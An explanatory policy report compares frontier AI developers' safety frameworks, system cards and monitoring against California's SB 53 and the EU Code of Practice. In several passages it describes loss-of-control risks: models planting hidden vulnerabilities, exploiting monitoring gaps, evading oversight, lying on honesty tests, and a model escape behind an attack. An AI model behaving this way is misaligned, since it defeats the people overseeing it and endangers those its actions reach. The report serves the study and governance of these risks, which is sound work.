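OpenAI's examples for this tier are finishing complex software projects, inserting hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review, and exploiting gaps in monitoring when the model has an incentive to. A company could test the ability to insert hidden vulnerabilities by telling the model to plant flaws in programs and counting how often expert reviewers miss them. The tier concerns what a model can do, so a model that never deceives anyone in normal use could still reach it.

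OpenAI does not publish the success rate that would count as "reliably" evading detection. A model that works as well as an expert but cannot hide from monitoring also falls between the tiers, because it is too capable for Tier 1 but does not fully meet Tier 2.

OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except for "risks related to AI self-improvement", but none of the tiers specifically measures self-improvement. The Preparedness Framework does measure it, and its highest level includes a model that produces one model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024.

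The cyber tiers may already be out of date. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, the Astra model meets the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Tier 3 has almost the same wording as that threshold, so Astra very likely belongs there. The Code requires at least one tier that a company's models have not reached. Unless the version for the AI Office has a fourth cyber tier, OpenAI needs to add one.

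### Manipulation and nuclear weapons

Harmful manipulation has its own heading but no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring people's use of a model after release may work better than testing the model beforehand. This is plausible for influence operations, where the harm depends on how many accounts someone runs and whom they reach. But the Code requires developers to define tiers for manipulation and estimate the risk before release. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three categories. It had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because the risk did not fit that document's definition of severe harm.

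The tiers for weapons are also incomplete. OpenAI lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as one category, but defines Tiers 2 and 3 only for chemical and biological ones. It gives three reasons for doing little nuclear assessment:

- much of the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified;
- builders also need fissile material, specialized equipment and ballistics;
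- researchers cannot fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

OpenAI says it will keep developing threat models and consult national security bodies on how to assess these risks. Its reasons are stronger for nuclear weapons than for radiological ones, because a device that scatters radioactive material needs neither fissile material nor ballistics.

### How OpenAI decides whether a risk is acceptable

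Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests with preset threshold scores. Meeting a threshold suggests that the model may have reached a new tier but does not prove it, while a low score can help rule it out. OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, and makes an overall judgement. It treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better tools or prompts may improve the result.

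OpenAI next considers the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. It weighs the scale and probability of harm, reviews the tiers and adds a safety margin. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce it enough. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may deploy the model, and it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

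OpenAI does not define "acceptable", so readers cannot tell, for example, whether it would release a model with a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe. xAI's June framework uses the same words about reviewing the tiers "for each systemic risk category", but OpenAI publishes most of the tiers it reviews.

### Reporting and responsibility

OpenAI treats the Code's Model Report and SB 53's transparency report as the same document. This is confusing, because a Model Report goes to the AI Office, while a transparency report must be public. OpenAI separately promises to publish details of its assessments in system cards or other reports when it launches a model.

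For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI will update the Model Report if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. It gives further training that changes the model's capabilities and a serious incident as examples. Every six months it will also decide whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
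- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

These exceptions closely follow the Code, but the one for unchanged capabilities is broader. The Code exempts a model that has not changed, whereas OpenAI also exempts one that has changed without becoming materially more capable. This exception would apply if OpenAI weakened a model's refusals without changing its capabilities, although OpenAI might still have to update the report because of the increased risk.

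OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code, so the Commission would probably impose any fine on the Irish company. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes", but OpenAI does not explain whether that board can block a European release that managers in the United States have approved.

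### Firm and qualified promises

Some of OpenAI's promises are firm enough for an outsider to check. The company says it will publish and justify material changes to the framework in a changelog within 30 days, as SB 53 requires. It also says it will assess the framework at least once every 12 months, but does not promise to publish the results.

The security section also states that model execution is "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolated environments with limited outgoing network access. The escape behind the Hugging Face attack came less than two months later. It does not prove the statement false, because a model can break through a restriction that is in place, but the Attorney General could check the statement against OpenAI's records.

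The commitment on outside experts is much weaker. OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" their input, including from independent evaluators, so it could consult nobody without breaking this commitment. That is probably enough for SB 53 but not for the Code, which calls for a signatory to justify using no outside evaluators. Even the Preparedness Framework is firmer, because it commits OpenAI to working with third parties when OpenAI decides that a model needs deeper testing and such testing is available and feasible.

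OpenAI also says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests between full risk assessments. The Code requires a framework to state when the company will run such tests during development. OpenAI suggests occasions for them, such as the release of an updated model, but does not commit to any.

### Comparison with the Preparedness Framework

When OpenAI (2026) announced the Governance Framework, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework applies parts of that approach to legal requirements.

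| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | OpenAI's own safety policy | Compliance with SB 53 and the Code |
| Harms | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harms, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Risks with defined levels | Chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber offence, loss of control |
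| Safeguards for each level | Listed | Not listed |
| Highest level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No such rule |
| If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards, under certain conditions | No such exception |

The missing list of safeguards is the most important difference. If a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, the Preparedness Framework requires protection against misuse at the "High" standard before external release, while the Governance Framework requires "appropriate" safeguards. Under the Code, a framework should set out the safeguards for each tier, so the fuller European version should contain them, but California's framework does not.

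A breach of the Preparedness Framework alone is therefore less likely to violate SB 53 than it was before 28 May. Anthropic's separation of its two policies has a similar effect. However, OpenAI says the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for how it decides on releases. The Attorney General could argue that at least this appendix is part of the legal framework. Under the appendix, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, but only the full board can reverse it.

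If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework until May, replacing it with the Frontier Governance Framework removed the list of safeguards from the enforceable text. That would probably be a material modification, which OpenAI had to justify publicly within 30 days. In its announcement, OpenAI explained why it wrote the new document, but not why it left out the list.

### When misalignment safeguards are required

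The Governance Framework does not settle the February dispute. It omits both the disputed line, which requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, and the condition about autonomy that OpenAI said it had intended. The loss-of-control tiers take account of autonomy, which is closer to OpenAI's reading, but OpenAI does not connect any tier to a particular safeguard. It also applies its risk assessment to internal models only "in some cases", without saying which.

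The Preparedness Framework therefore remained the main public source for the rule. The rule's scope was already narrow, because cybersecurity is the only category that triggers these safeguards, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025. After the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards.

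OpenAI changed its monitoring in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system, which covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol use tools, and all tool use by Astra. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a considerable improvement on OpenAI's February monitoring, which reviewed actions only afterwards.

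The new monitoring depends on how capable a model is and what it is doing, so staff do not first have to decide whether it has long-range autonomy. But OpenAI announced the rules in a blog post and has not added them to the published Governance Framework. It said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to include the new safeguards. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework for the safety documents it thinks developers should be required to have before continuing a major training run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring among the safeguards for internal deployment.

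### Later versions and criticism

OpenAI is not known to have published a later version of the Governance Framework. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies, found only formatting changes to the framework's web page up to 9 September, but it did not track the document itself. OpenAI promised to keep the framework up to date with its policies and procedures for SB 53 and the Code, and the August changes to monitoring and security are a good reason for a new version.

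The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five companies, including OpenAI, had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. All three criticisms apply to the Governance Framework to some extent. OpenAI publishes no scores for its tiers, and it relies on the Preparedness Framework to explain who approves a release. It uses external security audits but does not promise an independent audit of its risk assessments. OpenAI is not known to have replied to these points.

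In September, the Midas Project made a more specific complaint, that OpenAI had released three models without the promised tiers in four categories. The complaint seems to overstate the promise, because manipulation has no tiers and OpenAI says it uses tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI also does not expressly promise to publish each model's tier. But it does promise to review the tiers before accepting a risk and to publish details of its assessments, and SB 53 requires it to summarize the results. Without the tiers, readers cannot check whether OpenAI applied its own system.

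## The frameworks of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate compliance documents, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are not known to have done so. The latter four each had a voluntary framework before SB 53 existed, and all but Amazon are known to have revised theirs in early 2026. Only Microsoft's framework mentions both SB 53 and the Code. Meta refused to sign the Code, but it publishes more specific test thresholds than Google or Microsoft.

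| | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework on 1 January 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | Frontier Governance Framework, version 1 (February 2025) | Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) |
| Latest known version | 3.1 (17 April 2026) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 (7 April 2026) | February 2026 | The same |
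| Names SB 53 or the Code | Neither, apart from a footnote link to Anthropic's page on SB 53 | Neither | Both | Neither; it is older than both |
| Risk categories | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Chemical and biological; cyber; loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; advanced autonomy; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; automated AI research |
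| Thresholds | Described in words, at two levels of harm | Described in words, with some example scores | Four levels for three of the five risks | One critical threshold for each risk |
| Internal use | Safeguards for high-risk internal uses | Regular assessments, with summaries to authorities "as appropriate" | No separate section | Safeguards tied to deployment |

### How Google adapted its framework

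Google first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Version 3.0, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), came out a week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 and was in force when the Act took effect. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation and expanded the oversight of internal deployments, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Google covered manipulation, which the Code requires but SB 53 does not, about two months after the Commission published the Code.

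The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), resembles the Code's process more closely, although Google does not mention the Code. Its five steps run from identifying risks to deciding whether they are acceptable. Google will fully reassess a modified model if its new capabilities "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the risks. The Code uses much the same test for updating a Model Report.

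The framework's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards:

- **Weapons:** the model gives people with low to medium resources enough help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat to add expected harm "at severe scale".
- **Cyber:** it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to do the same.
- **Manipulation:** it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google calls this level exploratory.
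- **AI research:** at the lower of two levels, its use has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates. At the higher one, it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

Version 3.1 added two Tracked Capability Levels, which are meant to identify "significant but not severe" harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The other covers models that can work out details of their own situation and get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. Version 3.0 had treated misalignment as a separate, exploratory subject.

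The lower, tracked levels could help Google comply with SB 53. Google does not put a number on "severe" harm, but if it means thousands of deaths, as in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the tracked level could cover smaller attacks that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. But Google has no tracked level for cyberattacks, so a model that could contribute to $1.5 billion in damage might fall below its only cyber threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's staff, also criticises the unclear line between significant and severe harm.

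Google also raised its recommended security for models at the critical levels for weapons, cyber and manipulation. It had recommended Security Level 2 on a scale for protecting model weights devised by RAND, a research organisation. Its new "Security Level 2+" adds measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google recommends Security Levels 3 and 4 for the two critical levels for AI research.

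These levels are recommendations, and Google can accept less in several cases. It can decide that its security is adequate because it matches what other companies apply to similar models, or that the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. When it judges safeguards against misuse, it can also consider that a competitor's equally capable model has weaker ones, since releasing its own model would then add little risk. That reasoning is sound for one company, but if every developer used it, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

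Google treats internal use differently depending on the risk. It requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company, and relies on background checks and access restrictions to prevent misuse by staff. For AI research and misalignment, the safeguards also apply to "high-risk internal deployments", such as using a model to build internal security systems or to automate AI research. Once a model reaches the tracked level for stealth, Google will periodically assess the risk that it is misaligned, including in internal use. Google does not mention the summaries of risk from internal use that SB 53 requires developers to send to OES.

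If SB 53 covers Google, the company must publicly justify material changes to its framework, and version 3.1 was probably one. Google's change log gives few reasons for the changes, though the framework explains some of them, including the purpose of the tracked levels. According to the GovAI post, this was the only version Google released without a press release. Google mostly tightened its rules, so the missing reasons matter less than if it had loosened them. Google DeepMind also keeps all four versions online, so the public can compare them, which it can't do with the versions of Anthropic's compliance framework.

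The GovAI post tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to write a separate compliance document. If the Frontier Safety Framework is Google's framework under SB 53, the Attorney General can enforce the company's main safety policy, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have kept many of their strongest promises in voluntary documents. But much of Google's policy is too vague to enforce easily. Google involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". Its governance section is a single paragraph, and the post points out that Google does not say who is responsible for which decisions or who can block a release.

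Google still used both kinds of level in October 2026, when it assessed a new model in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

### Meta before and after SB 53

Meta rejected the Code but publishes largely comparable material now that state law requires it, with one clear omission, harmful manipulation. Meta had a framework before the law required one, though. It had based its earlier Frontier AI Framework on voluntary commitments it signed in May 2024, and version 1.1 was in force when SB 53 took effect.

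Meta replaced that version with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026. The next day, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had launched a new model, Muse Spark, after testing it under the updated framework. The launch may therefore explain the timing just as well as the new law does. The table is based on Meta's change log.

| Subject | Before April 2026 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
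| Main risks | Cyber; chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| Risks under study | | Radiological and nuclear; physical autonomy, such as control of drone swarms |
| When a model counts as high or critical risk | It would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | It would "substantially contribute to" one |
| Response to critical risk | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Response to high risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
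| Models covered | Those that exceed the most advanced existing models | Those likely to be especially capable in a risk area, or trained with at least 10^26 operations |
| Who decides | No named post | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Reports | No set criteria | A "preparedness report" for each closed or open release, and reports on risks from internal use |

Several additions match SB 53 so closely that Meta probably wrote them with the Act in mind, although it does not name it. Meta uses the Act's threshold of 10^26 operations and, like the Act, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. Meta also promises to explain redactions, justify changes to the framework, give authorities summaries of risks from internal use, and let employees report dangers anonymously.

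Meta's wording also resembles the Code's. Meta will update its framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe the framework's adequacy or its own adherence "has been materially undermined". Google has a nearly identical rule, and the Code requires signatories to assess both adequacy and adherence. Meta objected that parts of the Code went beyond the AI Act, but it has voluntarily adopted at least this part.

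The change from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute" makes more models subject to safeguards. If models from Meta and two other companies could each help a terrorist group make a known pathogen, none would uniquely enable the attack, so Meta might not have rated its model as high risk under the old standard. Under the new standard, it would have to give the model that rating if the model was a material factor.

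Meta's response to high and critical risk has become more permissive. Its old labels for these levels were "Do not release" and "Stop", but Meta can now deploy a model in either class once safeguards have reduced its risk to "moderate or lower". Oddly, Meta promises protections to prevent the theft of high-risk models' weights, but for critical models, which are more dangerous, it promises them only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

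#### Meta's test thresholds

Meta gives readers more to check than Google does, because it publishes some scores:

- **Cyber.** Meta first gives a model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If it succeeds at least 75% of the time in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and will not deploy it until harder tests are complete. One example of a result that would confirm the rating is breaking into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.
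- **Biology.** For a model that could contribute to an attack, Meta's example of an acceptable result is at least 80% refusals or safe answers on BioTIER, a test from SecureBio. When testers use jailbreaks, the figure falls to 40%.
- **Loss of control.** Closer testing begins if, for example, a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. Meta then looks at whether it can do a senior research engineer's work or evade monitoring. It gives at least 40% on MASK, the honesty test xAI used, as an example of an acceptable score.

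Some of these limits are lenient. A model could give unsafe answers to up to 60% of jailbroken biology questions and still meet Meta's example limit, though Meta also requires "strong additional evidence" that safeguards can withstand attacks. Meta does not specify which MASK score it means. If it means the share of questions on which a model does not lie, a model could lie on 60% of them and pass, which would be looser than the 50% limit xAI abandoned.

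Meta calls the biology and MASK figures illustrative and says it may revise them, so the Attorney General would struggle to treat a missed score as a breach. Still, anyone can compare the figures with Meta's published results and ask for an explanation, as AI Lab Watch did with xAI's figures.

#### What Meta leaves out

Meta's framework has no category for harmful manipulation. It covers large-scale scams under cyber risk, but not, for instance, a model that shifts voters' beliefs. The omission does not breach SB 53. In Europe, Meta could use the framework as part of its own case that it complies with the AI Act, but it would have to address manipulation separately.

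The Code's first category includes radiological and nuclear threats, which Meta lists only as emerging risks. Meta argues that the main obstacle to a nuclear attack is access to materials, not expert knowledge. OpenAI gives a similar reason for doing little nuclear testing. Meta's treatment of these threats matters more in California, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with radiological and nuclear weapons. Meta could argue that its models pose no foreseeable and material risk of that kind, but it sets no threshold for determining when they would.

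Two other passages may fall short of SB 53:

- **Limited releases.** Meta promises a preparedness report "in a timely manner" for each closed or open release. Before that, it may give a model to a small percentage of its users after a preliminary assessment, and publish the findings later. SB 53 has no exception for small public trials, so a transparency report could be due before the trial begins.
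- **The first three months of 2026.** Meta's earlier framework did not have loss of control as a risk category, but SB 53 requires a framework to cover the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight. If the Act already applied to Meta in January, its framework was probably incomplete until April.

Meta now pays more attention to internal use. It recognises that a loss of control is about as likely inside the company as after a release, and promises to base its internal-use reports on monitoring and tests. It is also more specific than Google about who is in charge, though not entirely consistent. In one passage, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a deployment, but in another, every deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval.

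### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft is the most open about why it revised its framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covered weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) added loss of control and harmful manipulation. In the change log, Microsoft attributes the update to the Code, SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, a state law similar to SB 53. OpenAI's framework of the same name is unrelated.

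Microsoft tests every model these laws cover for general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering, and repeats the tests at least every six months. If a model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft assesses it more closely and rates each risk as low, medium, high or critical. For autonomy, a high rating means the model can complete a range of tasks that would take a person several days, or can do most coding at an expert's level. Microsoft will deploy a model only when safeguards have brought every rating down to low or medium. It promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot do this, which is a firmer commitment than Meta's current wording.

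It also assesses models that it adapts from other developers if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Microsoft's framework sets no thresholds for its two new categories, loss of control and manipulation. Microsoft writes that it is still researching how to test for them and what level of risk to accept. The Code requires signatories, including Microsoft, to define measurable tiers for both, so Microsoft does not meet this requirement unless the AI Office has a fuller version than the public one. Meta did not sign the Code, but its framework does set thresholds for loss of control. Microsoft's framework also has no section on internal use, one of the ten topics SB 53 requires, although its tests during training would catch some of the same dangers.

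Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* dates from the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, several months before the Commission published the Code and Newsom signed SB 53. Amazon developed it with feedback from METR. It covers weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research, and Amazon says it applies safeguards before deploying any model that reaches a critical threshold. The framework has no category for harmful manipulation, which Amazon agreed to assess by signing the Code.

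Amazon is not known to have updated its framework. An old framework can still be valid, because SB 53 requires a yearly review but not a yearly update. However, Amazon wrote this one before California had settled the ten topics or its definition of catastrophic risk. That matters only if Amazon has to comply with SB 53.

### Why nobody outside can list the companies SB 53 covers

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all have revenues far above $500 million, so whether they are large frontier developers depends on whether they have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Developers often keep the amount of computation they use secret. California is not known to publish a register of covered companies, and National Law Review advises companies to do their own "threshold analysis". Each company therefore makes the first decision about whether the law applies to it,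 usually in private.

Published accounts do not settle which companies the Act covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no current model meets the threshold, which it puts "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. It also says that the Act covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Because high revenue alone does not bring a company under the Act, both statements can be true only if those companies have started, but not finished, training runs above the threshold.

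The claim of "several orders of magnitude" is almost certainly wrong. It would mean a gap of at least a hundredfold, but AI News cited an estimate of 5 × 10^25 operations for Meta's Llama 4, which is half the Californian threshold.

The companies' behaviour also suggests that some models have passed the threshold, or that training runs large enough to do so have begun. Anthropic included itself among "frontier AI developers" when it published its compliance framework, xAI declared that it complied with the Act, and OpenAI named the company within its group responsible for compliance. These three are very probably covered, because although a developer might comply as a precaution, it has little reason to risk penalties under a law that does not apply to it.

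The position of the other four is less clear. If the estimate for Llama 4 is right, that model did not bring Meta under SB 53, and Meta may have become a frontier developer only with a later model. Meta's use of the 10^26 figure does not resolve this, because its framework also covers smaller models that are especially capable in a risk area. Microsoft ties its tests to the laws' definitions but does not name the models that meet them. Google's framework gives no compute threshold.

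Computing power is also becoming a less reliable guide to capability. Fortune reported Meta's claim that it can now match Llama 4 Maverick, one of its earlier models, with less than a tenth of the computing power. As methods improve, a developer could build a dangerous model without reaching 10^26 operations. Brookings reports a concern that companies might deliberately stay just below that threshold. The California Legislature accepted in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

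A published framework does not prove that SB 53 covers the company. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such policies in December 2025. They are the seven developers whose frameworks are discussed here, plus Nvidia, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic. Many of these policies grew out of voluntary commitments made before SB 53 existed.

Little is known about how the Act applies to several other important developers:

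- **Nvidia** has a published policy and easily passes the revenue test. It is a large frontier developer if it has trained or started training a model above the compute threshold, but it is not known to have said whether it has.
- **Mistral AI** is not on METR's list. It signed the Code, but SB 53 has a higher compute threshold and a revenue test, so Mistral may owe the AI Office a framework without having to publish one for California.
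- **Chinese developers** are also absent from METR's list. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, not by where it has its headquarters, so a large company such as Alibaba could be covered. California has not yet tested whether it can enforce the Act against a developer with little or no business in the state.

If one of these companies publishes no framework, the public cannot tell whether it is breaking the law or is not covered by it. The Attorney General could investigate, but would first need evidence of how much computing power the company had used.

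## Reports on individual models checked against the required contents

The latest system cards and safety reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI cover the main risk items on SB 53's list for transparency reports. But the list is easy to satisfy, because a company can address every item without making clear which of its own thresholds a model has reached. An EU Model Report must contain much more, and the public can reconstruct only part of its contents.

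### The checklist applied to one model

The Act lists seven basic facts and four summaries about catastrophic risk, but does not specify how detailed any of them must be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is useful to check in full because it refers to both regimes. Anthropic writes that it complies with SB 53 and the Code through its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), which confirms that the FCF is also its European framework. The company also names Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the provider of its models in the European Economic Area.

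Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards in areas such as biology and is open only to vetted people and organisations. In the table, "partial" means Anthropic addresses an item without fully answering it.

| Item | Rating | What Anthropic provides | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | Present | Web address | Cover |
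| Way to contact the developer | Present | Link to a support page | 12 |
| Release date | Present | 1 September 2026, as the date of the card | Cover |
| Languages | Partial | A statement that Claude is multilingual, but no list | 11 |
| Kinds of output | Present | Text only | 11 |
| Intended uses | Present | General use for Fable; use by vetted customers for Mythos | 2, 11 |
| Restrictions on use | Present | Link to the Usage Policy; blocked tasks in biology and cybersecurity | 11–12 |
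| Summary of risk assessments | Present | Chemical and biological weapons, AI research, misalignment, cyber and manipulation | 2–4 |
| Results | Present | A finding for each of these, one of them inconclusive | 2–4 |
| Part played by third parties | Present | General description, and a section on outside tests of AI research | 13, 40 |
| Other steps under the framework | Present | Safeguards, and the use of outside testers' findings in launch decisions | 2–3, 13 |

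The card does not list the languages Claude supports, which is a small gap. Anthropic warns that the quality of Claude's output varies by language and reports multilingual test results near the end of the card, but those results do not show which languages Claude supports.

A larger gap, which does not affect the ratings, is that Anthropic's card has no heading for radiological or nuclear weapons, though SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and the FCF both include them. The Act requires a summary only of the assessments a company carried out under its framework. If Anthropic did not assess these weapons for this model, it had nothing to summarise, and the legal question would be whether the FCF required an assessment.

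The "other steps" item is similarly loose. The FCF covers protecting model weights, but the card has no section on it. The card does link to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which discusses weight security.

Anthropic states its conclusions most clearly for chemical and biological weapons. It judges that the model can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon of this kind, a level it calls CB-1. It thinks, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic says the model is the strongest it has released for cyber offence, but does not give its FCF tier for cyber offence in the executive summary.

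### Three later reports

The next table covers three newer models and the five items that matter most for timing and risk. Its sources are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol.

| Item | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
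| Release date | Present: 22 September 2026, on the cover | Partial: the cover gives only the month, October 2026 | Present: 17 November 2026, as the date of publication |
| Summary of risk assessments | Present: executive summary, from p. 2 | Present: misuse from p. 21, loss of control from p. 63 | Present: section 2 |
| Results | Present: a conclusion on weapons, AI research and misalignment, p. 2 | Present: conclusions on pp. 31, 39, 53 and 72 | Present: a rating in each of three categories |
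| Part played by third parties | Present: includes METR's summary of its tests | Present: pp. 19–20, 30, 38 and 52 | Present: includes a laboratory test by Sequitur Research |
| Other steps under the framework | Present: biological and cyber safeguards, p. 2 | Present: safeguards and monitoring, pp. 8–11; tests of safeguards, pp. 55–62 | Present: internal deployment, section 1.2; safeguards, section 2.2 |

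The table omits xAI and Meta, so it is not evidence for or against their reports. The undefined thresholds in xAI's public framework would complicate any check of its card for Grok 4.6. Meta's preparedness report for Muse Spark would be the place to look for these items.

The cover of Google's report omits the day of publication, so a reader cannot tell from it whether Google met SB 53's deadline of publishing the report by the time it released the model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the release on 13 October, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a companion post about safety, appeared the same day. A late report is therefore unlikely, but the report itself should include the full date.

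In other respects, Google's report has the widest scope of the three. One of its categories covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, whereas OpenAI's equivalent section and the weapons paragraph in Anthropic's summary cover only biological and chemical ones. Google's report also spends about 14 pages on harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not require. For each misuse risk, it describes how harm could occur, assesses the model against Google's thresholds, explains how Google drew out the model's full abilities, and covers outside testing, all of which a Model Report should include under the Code. Google also calls the document a "Safety & Security Report", close to the Code's full name for a Model Report, so it probably wrote the report with the Code in mind.

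#### Ratings from another framework

OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. OpenAI rated only Astra High for AI self-improvement. The ratings are clear, but they come from OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, and SB 53 requires results under the company's legal framework, the Frontier Governance Framework.

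Critical for cybersecurity roughly matches Tier 3 in the legal framework, and High for biological and chemical capabilities roughly matches Tier 2. The self-improvement rating has no equivalent tier, and none of the ratings correspond to the framework's tiers for loss of control. The Midas Project complained in September about missing tiers for earlier models, and the use of Preparedness ratings raises the same issue for GPT-6.2. OpenAI could resolve it with one table that gives each model's tier.

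#### Comparison with earlier models

Anthropic bases much of its case for Opus 5.5 on the model's resemblance to Mythos 5.1. It writes that the two differed only modestly in tests on chemical and biological risks, and that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Readers have to look up those weaknesses in the earlier Mythos 5.1 card to judge the argument.

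Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, issued in July, uses the same method. Anthropic argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 had no new concerning alignment properties.

Such comparisons save work and are often reasonable. The Code allows a version of them, in which a signatory can rely on a safe reference model if it shows that both models meet set criteria. But if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a company might never find a release that calls for a fresh assessment, even as the small gains add up to a large one. Comparing every model with a fixed threshold avoids this problem, and Anthropic does so in part. For instance, it reports that its internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development.

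### When a result lets readers judge the risk

Much of a system card is routine. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents, says in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that many things "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as a reader would expect. Intended uses are an example. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as a model for "your hardest projects" and Sol as one for everyday work. Such a description could satisfy a reporting requirement without helping anyone estimate a risk.

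The difference is clearer with outside testing, where the same item in a report can be either a formality or strong evidence. In the executive summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that "external testing produced findings consistent with" its view of the model's AI research abilities. This shows that third parties took part, but not what they tested or how thoroughly.

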